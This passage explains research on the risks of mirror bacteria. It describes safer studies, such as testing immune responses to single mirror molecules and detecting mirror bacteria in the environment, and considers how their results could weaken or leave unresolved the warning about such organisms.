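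Researchers could learn part of the answer more safely. Adamala and colleagues suggest studying how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules and developing ways to detect mirror bacteria in the environment, neither of which requires building an organism. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) describes one possible detection method. Detection could give early warning of an accident or secret work, but it wouldn't stop bacteria that had already spread widely.

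These safer studies could also count against the warning. If immune systems responded strongly to a wide range of mirror molecules, the chain would be much weaker at the step that now has the best evidence. A weak response would leave more doubt, because a whole bacterium might still starve outdoors or be detected by the immune system in some way that a single molecule isn't. Critics could then reasonably complain that no permitted experiment could supply the proof of safety required.
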